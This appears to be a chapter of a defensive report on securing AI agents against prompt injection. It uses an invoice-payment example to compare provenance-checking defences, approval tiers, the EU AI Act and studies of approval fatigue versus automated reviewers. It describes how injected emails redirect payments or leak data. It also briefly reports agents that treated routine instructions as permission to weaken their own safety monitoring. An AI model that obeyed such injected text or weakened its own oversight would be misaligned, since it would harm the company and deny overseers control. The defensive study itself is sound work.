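ROPE, the system that Ma and colleagues propose, lets the agent read everything and change its plan freely. It restricts only where the sensitive inputs to a tool call may come from. Before the task starts, a model reads the user's request and sets a rule for each sensitive input. For example, a rule might require an account number to appear in the request, in a message from a sender named in the request, or in the user's own records. Ordinary code then looks for the value in the permitted sources.

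The code relies on facts the platform has authenticated, such as an email sender's verified address, and never on a message's description of itself. It also requires a complete match, so a trusted text that mentions notevil.com does not allow an agent to send data to evil.com.

In one test, a user told the agent to follow John's emailed instructions for updating a software project. An older defence blocked the steps because they were not in the original plan, and another hid the sender's name, so the agent could not find the email. ROPE identified John as a source the user had named, and the agent finished the job.

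On AgentDyn, ROPE held attack success to between 0.2% and 0.3% across four models. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, the defended agent completed 36.7% of tasks, about four-fifths of the undefended agent's rate. ROPE's main configuration used Claude Opus 4.8 to set the rules. When cheaper models set them, the rules were looser and attack success rose to as much as 5.8%. Adding a fixed minimum standard for every rule reduced attack success to zero, but the agent then completed at most 18.3% of tasks.

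Several other systems have reported attack success rates near zero. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* describes SARA, which lets outside text suggest an action but checks the user's request and earlier authorised steps for the authority to take that action. A suggested value does not become more trustworthy by reappearing in the agent's history. Attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time in four main tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. SARA still depends on a model's judgement, which an attacker might influence.

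The checks in *SPILLWAY* need less interpretation. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) observe that tools return a sender's or payee's identity in a dedicated field, while attackers mostly write in free text. Their system allows a destination if the user named it or if a tool returned it in such a field, with a few exceptions. It also deletes suspicious passages before the agent reads them, including any claim that a payee's account has changed, so it would remove the packaging supplier's supposed new account number from the fraudster's email.

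Under AgentDojo's standard attack, SPILLWAY never let an action reach an attacker's destination on any of three models. One of its deletion rules looks for the markers that this attack puts around its text, which makes the result slightly less impressive. Attacks generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning succeeded less than 1% of the time, but Lim and colleagues replayed them without letting the attacker adapt to SPILLWAY.

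*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the effects of each call against the permissions derived from the user's request. The paper reports that the system had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons, and that an adaptive search against 30 targets found no successful attacks. If the true success rate were 10%, thirty independent attempts would all fail about 4% of the time, so the search rules out only fairly high rates. The system's formal guarantee covers a strict configuration, but the experiments used one that can restore calls after the strict checks have blocked them.

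The developers of these systems ran nearly all of the tests themselves. Ma and colleagues, however, tested other people's defences with attacks that a language model kept revising. Attack success against DRIFT, which checks actions against an expected plan, rose from 7.1% to 28.5% on one model. Against Progent it exceeded 12% on two models, compared with 2.6% in Narisetty and colleagues' smaller test. Against ROPE it hardly changed. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested that work inside the model, so checks outside the model do seem harder to defeat, but no equally determined attacker from outside ROPE's team has tested it yet.

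Most of these experiments also used older or smaller models that are easy to manipulate. The checks should prevent fewer attacks on a newer model because fewer would succeed anyway, but they can still help. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the attacks on its own, and Progent lowered the attacks' success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

### Wrong labels and allowed tools

Every label depends on an earlier decision about which sources to trust. The usual assumption that whatever the user types is trustworthy fails when the clerk pastes a supplier's email into the conversation. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Verifying a sender's address proves only which mailbox a message came from, so a fraudster who has taken over the packaging supplier's real mailbox passes the test.

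An agent can also corrupt a source that later checks rely on, for example by saving the fraudster's number in the supplier's record. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues require any value written to a trusted record to pass a check at least as strict as any later check that relies on it. The invoice company would have to apply its strictest rule to changes of bank details, even though no money moves at that step.

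Attackers can exploit a tool the agent is expected to use by altering its input. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill. A message from elsewhere then supplies a different account. The agent still calls the payment tool with the right amount, so checking the tool's name would not reveal the attack. ToolFence requires the recipient to come from the bill that the user specified. With Alibaba's Qwen3-max model, it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero and reduced task completion by two percentage points. In a sample of runs, it took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL.

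ToolFence's rule helps only if the bill is accurate. Checks on origin also leave the agent some choice among permitted values. An email from a dishonest supplier might lead the invoice agent to pay that supplier instead of the right one, since both accounts are in the company's records.

### False text and indirect leaks

Ma and colleagues classified all 51 cases in which the standard attack succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, which recommended a hotel that the attacker had promoted. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient. In one task, a user asked the agent to summarize an article and send the summary to Alice, and the agent sent her a phishing link from the article. Alice was the right recipient, and a rule about where data came from cannot determine what a message to her should contain. The other seven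 cases involved values that the user had left entirely to untrusted text.

CaMeL, Progent and SPILLWAY also exclude harm of this kind, which includes a false account number in a summary that a clerk relies on.

Information can leak through an agent's choices as well as its words. For example, an agent might reply to a supplier only when the company's records show a dispute. Even if the reply contains nothing confidential and passes the label check, its arrival reveals the dispute. Costa and colleagues exclude such leaks from FIDES's guarantee because preventing them would mean blocking almost all outgoing messages once the agent had read something confidential. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks in their own system, one of which depended on an attacker triggering an error.

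### Endorsement by a person

A strict check on origin also refuses some payments that the user wants. In one of ROPE's tests, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have written, so ROPE refused the payment, just as it would have if the number had been fraudulent. The invoice company faces this problem with every new supplier and every genuine change of bank.

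Someone then has to confirm that the number can be trusted. CaMeL can prompt the user when a label violates the policy, and Progent can do so when a task needs wider permissions. The user's answer overrides the monitor, so the security of the payment depends on what the user knows.

Suppose the monitor stops the $40,000 payment and asks the clerk to confirm the new account. The clerk compares the account number in the payment with the one on the invoice and finds that they match. The match doesn't show that the account belongs to the supplier, because the agent copied the number from the invoice, which the fraudster wrote. The clerk can settle the question by calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had, because the fraudster does not control the answer.

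The monitor can at least alert the clerk that such a call is necessary. Because ordinary code keeps the labels, the monitor can show that the account number came from today's email and differs from the one on record, without relying on the agent's description of the payment.

Costa and colleagues also mention the possibility of automatic endorsement, in which a system marks a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. They caution that relying on such detectors could weaken the guarantees. The classifier that Choi and colleagues tested missed every data injection, so it could well have passed an email in which only the account number was false.

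If the clerk mistakenly endorses an account number and the company saves it, the monitor will treat that number as trusted and let later payments to the account through.

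## Deciding which decisions stay with people

When a monitor stops the $40,000 payment until someone confirms it, the clerk at the screen may not have the authority to approve that amount, and the finance manager who does may never have heard of the supplier. The company should work out beforehand who decides what, including which decisions to split between the agent and a person.

### Four steps in one decision

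The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps:

- initiation, which is proposing what to do
- ratification, which is choosing the proposals that go ahead
- implementation, which is carrying them out
- monitoring, which is measuring how well the people responsible performed and rewarding them accordingly

"Human in the loop" can mean that a person initiates, ratifies, implements or monitors a decision. A clerk who types "pay the packaging supplier" and leaves the rest to the agent has initiated the payment. A clerk who clicks "approve" has ratified it. If the agent prepares a payment order and the clerk enters it on the bank's website, the clerk has implemented it. A clerk who reviews last week's payments is monitoring them.

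These clerks differ in their ability to stop the fraud. The clerk who typed the request never sees the account number, and the clerk who enters the order copies the fraudster's number. The clerk who approves the payment can stop it only if there is some way to know that the account is wrong. Monday's review probably comes too late for this payment, though it could prevent the next one. Anthropic's figure for tool calls with a human in the loop therefore doesn't measure how many of those people could have stopped a harmful action.

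Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation together "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argue that large companies survive, even though the managers who run them bear little of the cost of bad decisions, partly because these companies separate decision management from decision control. The same person can manage some decisions and control others, but nobody has exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision.

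They make an exception for small firms. If one or two people have all the relevant knowledge, it is efficient for them to both manage and control decisions, and making them the owners limits the danger because they then pay for their own mistakes. This exception does not extend to an AI agent, which loses nothing if it sends a payment to a fraudster. A sole trader can sensibly propose, approve and make a payment alone because the money is the trader's own, but even a one-person business has a reason to keep some control over an agent that does all three.

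Their theory concerns people with interests of their own. The invoice agent has no use for the $40,000, but a fraudster who manipulates the agent wants the money. If the agent both proposes and approves payments, the fraudster can control both steps.

The theory also helps explain why approval can be slow. Fama and Jensen call information "specific" when it is hard to pass from one person to another, and they expect organisations to let the people who have it propose and carry out decisions. The invoice agent has just read the email, the invoice and the order. The finance manager has read none of them, and needs either several minutes to read them or a summary. A summary from the agent is quick, but it may repeat whatever the fraudster wrote.

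### Who holds each step for the invoice agent

With the divided agent and narrower permissions described earlier, the company could assign the steps like this.

| Action | Initiation | Ratification | Implementation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a supplier's number | Reading agent | Finance manager, in advance | Reading agent | IT administrator, from access logs |
| Add an invoice to the payment queue | Reading agent | Finance manager, in advance, for invoices that match an order | Reading agent | Clerk, from a weekly sample |
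| Change a supplier's bank details | Clerk who receives the request | Accounts team member who phones the supplier | Second member of the accounts team | Finance manager, from a monthly list |
| Pay up to $10,000 | Payment agent | Finance manager, in advance | Payment agent | Accounts team, against the bank statement |
| Pay more than $10,000 | Payment agent | Finance manager, each time | Treasury team | Accounts team, against the bank statement |
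| Recall a payment | Anyone who notices a problem | Treasury team | Treasury team | Finance manager |
| Widen an agent's permissions | Clerk or IT administrator | Finance manager | IT administrator | Company's auditor |

The finance manager approves a whole class of actions in advance by setting a rule, which ordinary code then applies. The manager still holds the right to ratify small payments but exercises it once, when choosing the $10,000 cap, instead of several hundred times a month. The manager has to revisit the rule occasionally, because a cap that was sensible for forty suppliers may be too high for four hundred.

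The treasury team both ratifies and implements a recall, which goes against Fama and Jensen's principle, because recalls need to be fast. Money becomes harder to recover once it moves on from the first account, while a mistaken recall usually means only that an honest supplier gets paid late. The rights to stop the agent altogether and to tell outsiders about a breach raise similar questions.

The finance manager appears in every row of the table but in none of the implementation steps, which is a weakness if the manager goes on holiday. The company needs a named deputy with the same authority, or somebody will approve payments with the manager's password.

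### Criteria for keeping a decision

Six considerations bear on whether a person should ratify an action case by case.

The size of the possible loss is the most obvious factor in deciding whether a person should make a decision. It includes repetitions of the same mistake, because an agent that misreads one supplier's invoice format may cause a small loss three hundred times before anyone checks.

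Reversibility matters because it lets people correct mistakes. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings with one that emails outside parties, since nobody can unsend an email. An action that is reversible in principle, such as changing an account number, may still do lasting harm if nobody notices it in time. Scheduling every payment two days ahead would give the accounts team time to cancel a bad one.

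An action is more likely to be harmful if untrusted input could have determined what it does. IMDA recommends "taint tracing", which means mapping how untrusted data can move through a workflow. A payment is fairly safe in this respect if it goes to the account on record for the amount in the company's own purchase order, even if an email prompted it.

Effects on third parties need separate attention because they may not appear in the company's accounts. If the agent wrongly withholds $900 from a sole trader, the company has an extra $900 for a while, and the trader may miss a rent payment.

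A decision may need a person because it takes judgement or because it needs legitimacy, and people often confuse these reasons. Deciding how much to deduct for a delivery of damaged boxes takes judgement, because it depends on the state of the boxes, past dealings and other things that nobody has written down. This is a reason to keep the decision with a person only while people are better at it than agents. Ending a ten-year relationship with a supplier also needs legitimacy. Even if an agent would decide more accurately, the supplier may reasonably want the decision to come from somebody who can explain it, reconsider it and take the blame.

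Finally, a person needs enough time to decide. The World Economic Forum warns that agents may act faster than people can review their actions, and recommends time limits for escalation that match the agent's speed. A supplier invoice is usually due in weeks, so the invoice company can hardly ever use lack of time as an excuse.

### When the criteria conflict

These considerations usually lead to the same answer, but they can conflict in a security emergency, when the best response may be both urgent and irreversible.

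Suppose that at 3 a.m. a security agent finds signs that an intruder controls the server holding the supplier records. Disconnecting the server would stop the theft and take a minute to undo, while wiping it would destroy both the records and the evidence of what the intruder did. The agent should disconnect the server at once and wake someone to decide what to do next. This largely removes the conflict between acting quickly and leaving the decision to a person, because the urgent action is not the irreversible one. Designers should check whether the two can be separated in this way before giving an agent the power to do something permanent.

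Sometimes there is no such split. For example, an employee's stolen laptop might come online for only a few minutes, and erasing it remotely might be the only way to protect its files. The security manager can approve this in advance with a standing order that lets the agent erase any laptop whose owner has reported it stolen, provided that a recent backup exists. The agent should check both conditions in systems that a stranger cannot write to. If it accepted an email as a theft report, anyone could get a laptop erased.

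If an agent skips approval when time is short, fraudsters have an incentive to invent urgency. Honest suppliers also write "Pay today or we stop deliveries", so the threat doesn't show whether a request is genuine. The company should take the deadline from the contract or the purchase order. It should also check more carefully when a request for unusual speed comes in the same email as the payment details.

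A large transaction does not always need a person's approval. If the company moves $200,000 between two of its own accounts at the same bank, it can move the money back the same afternoon, no outside text influences the transfer and nobody else is affected. An agent could do this under a standing rule. Refusing to pay the sole trader's $900 involves far less money, but a person should make that decision because the trader bears the harm and had no say in the company's use of an agent.

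### When approval is worth its cost

For routine actions, a company can compare the expected benefit of case-by-case approval with its expected cost. Approval is worthwhile when

p·c·L > R + (1 − p)·f·V

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, *L* is the loss it would cause, *R* is the cost of one review, *f* is the chance that the reviewer wrongly refuses a good action, and *V* is the value of a good action.

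The left side is the average loss that review prevents. A review prevents a loss only if the action is harmful and the reviewer catches it, so the formula multiplies the loss by those two chances. The right side adds the reviewer's time to the average cost of refusing good actions.

Suppose that one in a thousand $40,000 payments is harmful, the finance manager catches half of the harmful ones and never refuses a good one, and each review costs $5 of the manager's time. The left side is 0.001 × 0.5 × $40,000, or $20, and the right side is $5. Over a thousand payments, the company would spend $5,000 on reviews and save $20,000 on average. With the same figures, review saves more than it costs on any payment above $10,000, the cap in the table above.

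Wrongful refusals can change whether review is worthwhile. Paying this supplier a week late might cost the company $200. If the manager holds up 2% of good payments, refusals cost about $4 per payment on average, and the threshold rises from $10,000 to about $18,000. If each delay stopped the production line and cost $1,000, the average would be about $20, and reviewing even the $40,000 payment would no longer be worthwhile.

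*L* should be the loss that remains after any recovery, so it is smaller when an action is easier to reverse. If the bank could recover three-quarters of the $40,000, *L* would be $10,000 and review would only break even.

*R* should include the cost of waiting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the report of the stolen laptop is mistaken, erasing the laptop by mistake would lose $5,000 of work, and a reviewer would catch 80% of mistakes. Review is then worth $400. If the reviewer answers within ten minutes and the expected loss from exposed data in that time is $300, the agent should wait. If the answer takes half an hour and the expected loss rises to $900, the agent should act without waiting. The company might do better to pay for an on-call reviewer than to debate what the agent may do without approval.

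All of these figures are invented. A real company could estimate *p* for ordinary errors from its records and *R* from the time reviews take. The catch rate is harder to estimate because it depends on what the reviewer can see and how many requests came before. The company would have to test its reviewers with requests it already knew were harmful.

### How an attacker changes the figures

The formula's *p* and *c* describe payments in general, but an attacker changes both by choosing which payment to attack and how the request looks.

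Suppose 5% of the emailed bank changes that reach the company are fraudulent, compared with one in a thousand of all payments. The fraudster has also prepared a convincing invoice and a plausible covering note, so a manager who looks only at those catches 1% of the frauds instead of half. The left side of the formula is 0.05 × 0.01 × $40,000, which is still $20, so review appears exactly as worthwhile as before.

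The loss that gets past the reviewer has changed enormously, though. On average it is *p*(1 − *c*)*L* per payment, which has risen from $20 to $1,980. The approval rule determines only whether a review improves on no review. A company also needs to ask whether the payment is acceptable after the review, which requires

(1 − p)·(1 − f)·V > p·(1 − c)·L + R

With *V* at $200 and no wrongful refusals, the left side is $190 and the right side is $1,985, so the company should not pay based on that review. A phone call to the supplier on a known number might cost $20 and catch 95% of the frauds, raising *c* in a way that asking the manager to concentrate harder would not. The right side then falls to $120, and paying on time becomes worthwhile.

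An attacker can also split a payment to stay below a threshold. Four payments of $9,900 move almost the whole $40,000, and with the original figures, reviewing each one would be worth only $4.95, just under the $5 it costs. The company should also limit the total paid to a supplier over a week or a month, and payments to a new account should count towards that limit from the first one.

### Decisions that expected cost should not settle

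Averages are a poor guide to losses that a company could not survive. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million costs $100 on average, and so does a 1% chance of losing $10,000. The invoice company would recover from losing $10,000 but might close after losing $10 million. It should put a hard limit on how much money any agent can move, even if the average loss is small.

The formula also fails when one party gains and another loses. If the company uses it, it should include the sole trader's loss in *L*, but the company would still decide how much hardship to the trader its own convenience justifies. Someone who favours expected cost might answer that people make this trade-off badly too, and that others can at least criticise an explicit figure. That is a fair argument for writing the figure down, but it does not justify letting an agent make the final decision on a disputed invoice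 when the trader has no one to appeal to.

Some estimates of *p* are also very unreliable. When a company connects a new tool or hears of a new kind of attack, its records contain nothing comparable, and a low estimate may only reflect that nobody has looked. A temporary requirement for approval gives the company time to collect evidence.

A change to the approval rules themselves does not fit the formula either, because it alters *p*, *c* and *L* for every later action.

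### Three frameworks compared

In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advises companies that build agents to sort the agents' actions into three tiers. The agent takes "autonomous" actions, which are low-risk and reversible, on its own. It takes "notify" actions, which carry medium risk, with an operator's knowledge. "Approve" actions, which are high-risk or irreversible, need a person's explicit approval. AWS also advises companies to enforce the tiers in a gateway between the agent and its tools, and to have software filter out actions that break policy before a reviewer sees them.

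The World Economic Forum's playbook sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For each "consequential event", meaning one with a significant legal, financial, security or similar impact, the company records why it is consequential, whether it is reversible, what checkpoint applies, who approves it and where to escalate it. The playbook says checkpoints don't have to involve a person every time, and that fixed rules in code can serve as checkpoints at scale. A cap on payments would be one such rule.

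The January 2026 version of IMDA's framework describes four levels of human involvement, from a person directing and approving every step to a person only auditing the agent afterwards. At the level called "Agent operates, human approves", a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. IMDA also lists actions that may need approval at any level, including high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and actions that exceed limits the user has set.

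Applied to the invoice agent, the three would probably give these results.

| Action | AWS | World Economic Forum | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a supplier | Autonomous | Permitted | No approval |
| Pay $2,000 immediately | Approve, because it is irreversible | Conditional, and a check in code may be enough | Approval, unless the company sets a minimum amount |
| Schedule $2,000 for Friday and tell a clerk | Notify | Conditional, with the same check | Arguably no approval until Friday |
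| Change a supplier's bank details | Approve | Conditional or prohibited, as the company decides | Approval, as an edit to sensitive data |

The main practical difference is in how the three treat the small payment. On a literal reading, AWS's tiers require a person to approve every irreversible payment, even one for $20, so the finance manager would get several hundred requests a month. The playbook leaves more to the company, which suits one that understands its risks but also lets a careless one mark nearly everything as permitted. Scheduling payments a few days ahead is a sensible way around the problem under any of the three.

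AWS also recommends time limits, so that an unanswered request goes to a second reviewer or falls back to a "safe default". Not paying is a safe default for a payment, but doing nothing about the server with an intruder in it is dangerous, so the company has to choose a default for each kind of action. AWS wants the reviewer to see the history of the agent's actions and its reasoning, which is the part a fraudster can most easily influence. IMDA instead wants short requests and warns against long logs. IMDA's advice seems better for a busy finance manager, provided that the short request states where the account number came from.

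A tier of prohibited actions is valuable because a tired reviewer cannot approve them. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, from May 2026, includes an example. According to a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, the automation company Dayos uses an agent to handle requests to its IT department. The agent resets passwords by itself, and people audit the resets biweekly. For moderately severe problems, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which a person must approve, but it cannot modify permissions at all.

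Dayos classes a password reset as low in severity and fully reversible. That is questionable, because resetting a password for an impostor gives them access to the employee's account, and they may copy its contents before anyone changes the password back. The classification is reasonable only if something outside the conversation verifies who is asking.

Users of Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another case that Rajah & Tann describe, can approve a type of command once and let the agent repeat it. Because that approval could also cover a suspicious command, the agent has to ask again when automated monitoring flags one. The invoice company could likewise have the finance manager review a $6,000 payment to a supplier that has never charged more than $500.

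The World Economic Forum based its playbook on workshops and interviews, and IMDA collected practices from government agencies and companies. Neither kind of evidence shows how much money a set of tiers saves or how much harm it prevents. The frameworks are more useful as lists of questions a company might forget to ask than as proof that three tiers work better than two or five.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

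Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The provider builds them into the system or identifies them for the organisation that uses it.

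In Fama and Jensen's terms, Article 14 mostly requires monitoring, with the power to intervene. It does not generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act relaxes this for some police, border and asylum uses.

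Whether Article 14 applies depends on what the system is for, and acting autonomously does not by itself make an agent high-risk. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists high-risk uses including scoring exams, sorting job applications, credit scoring that can deny people a loan, safety components in transport, and robot-assisted surgery. Paying supplier invoices is not on the list. If the invoice company used the same agent to rank job applicants, that use would probably be high-risk.

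The duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 amended the Act, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that it postponed the part containing the high-risk requirements. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, names human oversight among the postponed duties. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

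One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development. A provider that follows a published standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty. Until there is a published standard for human oversight, providers have to work out for themselves what "effectively" means. A system may technically let people intervene but give them too little time or information to do it well.

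### An agent's own permissions and monitoring

The case for keeping a decision with people is unusually strong when the decision is about an agent's own permissions or logs. An agent that can widen its own permissions can remove any other limit on it. If the payment agent can raise its $10,000 cap, the cap protects the company only as long as nobody persuades the agent to raise it. An agent that can switch off its own logs can also remove the evidence people would need to notice and correct the change. In Fama and Jensen's terms, it would control the decisions it manages.

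The danger exists even without a hostile outsider. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. An agent could similarly misread a clerk's request to "stop these alerts holding up the invoices" and turn off the alerts when the clerk wanted a backlog cleared.

The World Economic Forum requires new evidence and recorded human approval before an agent gets wider authority, and says people should review updates instead of letting them apply automatically. IMDA adds that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The invoice company needs that rule, but it isn't enough, because a hurried finance manager with access to everything could still give all of that access to an agent.

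There are serious objections to requiring a person to approve every change. Least privilege works best with narrow permissions that last for minutes, and an agent may need dozens of them in a day. A person who has to approve each one will soon stop reading the requests or grant a broad permission to avoid being asked again, and the agent will end up with more access than automatic decisions would have given it. People also misjudge permissions, as happened with the playbook permission in Dialogflow.

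CapScope and Progent both let code decide most permission changes within limits set before the agent reads any outside text. But a model wrote those limits too, so the tests of these systems do not show that an agent could safely choose a company's outer limits.

Another objection is that waiting for human approval can take too long. An agent that finds signs of its own compromise should be able to give up its access to the bank immediately, without waiting for an administrator to respond. Attack methods also change quickly, and a security agent may be able to write a useful alert for a new method within minutes of seeing it.

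These objections are good reasons to let agents reduce their own access, add monitoring, and obtain temporary permissions within a limit set by a person, but much weaker reasons to let them raise that limit, reduce monitoring, or change who must approve an action. A company can enforce most of this distinction in code by comparing the actions allowed before and after a change. This causes little delay because raising the limit is seldom urgent. When it is, someone on call can approve a temporary exception that expires automatically.

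Even changes in the safe direction can do harm. A manipulated agent could add so many alerts that nobody reads the important one, or give up its access to the bank on the day forty suppliers expect payment. A narrower payment policy can also favour a fraudster, as with Progent. The company should therefore limit how many alerts an agent can add and tell somebody whenever an agent gives up access.

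The company also has to define a permission change by its effect. An agent that cannot open the permissions page may still be able to edit a configuration file that the permissions system reads, or ask a more privileged agent to make the change. To prevent this, the company has to look for every way the agent could change its own limits, and repeat the search whenever it connects a new tool.

The person who asks to raise the limit on what an agent may do should not be the one who approves it. A clerk who wants the invoices finished by five has a good reason to say yes, and a supplier's email may have prompted the clerk's request. The finance manager is better placed to refuse, provided the request lists the new actions the agent could take instead of just naming a setting.

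## Approval prompts and automated reviewers

The finance manager's right to refuse a payment protects the invoice company only if the manager notices when a payment should be refused. An approval prompt requires a person to accept or refuse a proposed action before it runs. Most of the evidence on how well people answer these prompts comes from coding agents, and it is discouraging.

### The steps of an approval

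Suppose the invoice agent wants to make the $40,000 payment, which is above its cap. The approval could go like this:

1. The agent writes a tool call with the supplier's number, the account number, the amount and the date. The software around the model holds the call instead of running it.
2. The software shows the finance manager a prompt.
3. The manager checks what can be checked without the agent's help, such as the purchase order and the account on record.
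4. The manager approves or refuses. The software records who decided, when, what the prompt displayed and the exact call, and then runs that call or discards it.

Agent software may run a tool call without first asking for approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) tested several agent programs on their default settings by asking each to delete a note. Opencode and four toolkits for building agents deleted it without an approval prompt, while Crush and OpenAI's Codex asked first.

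The prompt may also give too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The finance manager would learn about as little from the prompt "Run payment batch 12?"

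At step 4, the approval must apply to exactly the call the manager saw. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point to European payment rules as a model. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes. The researchers also examined ten software frameworks that run agents and found that none produced an approval record an outsider could verify. The invoice company would want such a record if its bank or auditor asked what the manager had agreed to.

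### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as prompts accumulate. Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's suggestion, and it can affect a reviewer's decision on even the first prompt of the day. SiliconANGLE's opinion article *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026) lists both problems and a third, the "rubber stamp", in which the reviewer has no real power to change anything.

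Psychologists studied automation bias long before AI agents existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other, accurate instruments contradicted it.

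A finance manager could make both errors. If the agent doesn't mention that the supplier's account has changed, the manager may not check the account. If the agent reports that the invoice matches the order, the manager may approve it without opening the order.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These figures do not show that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a product should not treat it as consent to approve similar actions automatically.

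### Anthropic's comparison of testers and software

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and its automated reviewer, auto mode. An automated reviewer is a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

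The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed. They also got worse as a session went on, with their refusal rate falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so this figure alone is weak evidence. But someone who refused 3% of prompts at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones, and the testers did only slightly better than that late in a session. Users do reject some requests, including 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

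The comparison doesn't give a matching figure for wrongful blocks, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The best available figure is older and comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. At that rate, a task with 500 calls would have about two wrongful blocks. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reported at least one block in about 10% of its sessions but didn't say how many of the blocks were mistakes.

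Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

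### The catch rates applied to an invoice

The previous section's approval rule assumed a 50% catch rate. Using the measured rates instead, with the other figures unchanged (one harmful payment in a thousand, $5 per review and no wrongful refusals), gives these results.

| Catch rate | Value of reviewing the $40,000 payment | Smallest payment worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, the earlier assumption | $20.00 | $10,000 |
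| 17%, early in a session | $6.80 | about $29,400 |
| 13.6%, all testers | $5.44 | about $36,800 |
| 5%, after 50 or more prompts | $2.00 | $100,000 |

At a 13.6% catch rate, reviewing the $40,000 payment is barely worthwhile. At 5%, the company loses $3 on average each time the manager reviews it. The company would do better to replace the review than to drop it, because the $20 phone call from the earlier example, with its 95% catch rate, would be worth $38.

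The coding figures may not carry over to payments, though, and the differences between the two settings do not all point the same way. A finance manager who sees three requests a day is less likely to tire than a programmer who sees a hundred, and has the company's money at stake. The prompt is also easier to understand, since anyone can read a payee and an amount.

But Anthropic's testers could in principle have recognised the danger from the command itself. A fraudster's account number looks like a supplier's, so an alert manager who relied on the prompt alone could catch fewer than 13.6%. For the same reason, the automated reviewer's 89% is no more reliable as a guide. Software is also easier to check afterwards, because programmers can run it to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in finance, law or medicine may take significant effort.

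People performed much better in a study with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited US residents from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the task required. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones. About a third of these participants still approved an unneeded $25 airport lounge pass, and 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport.

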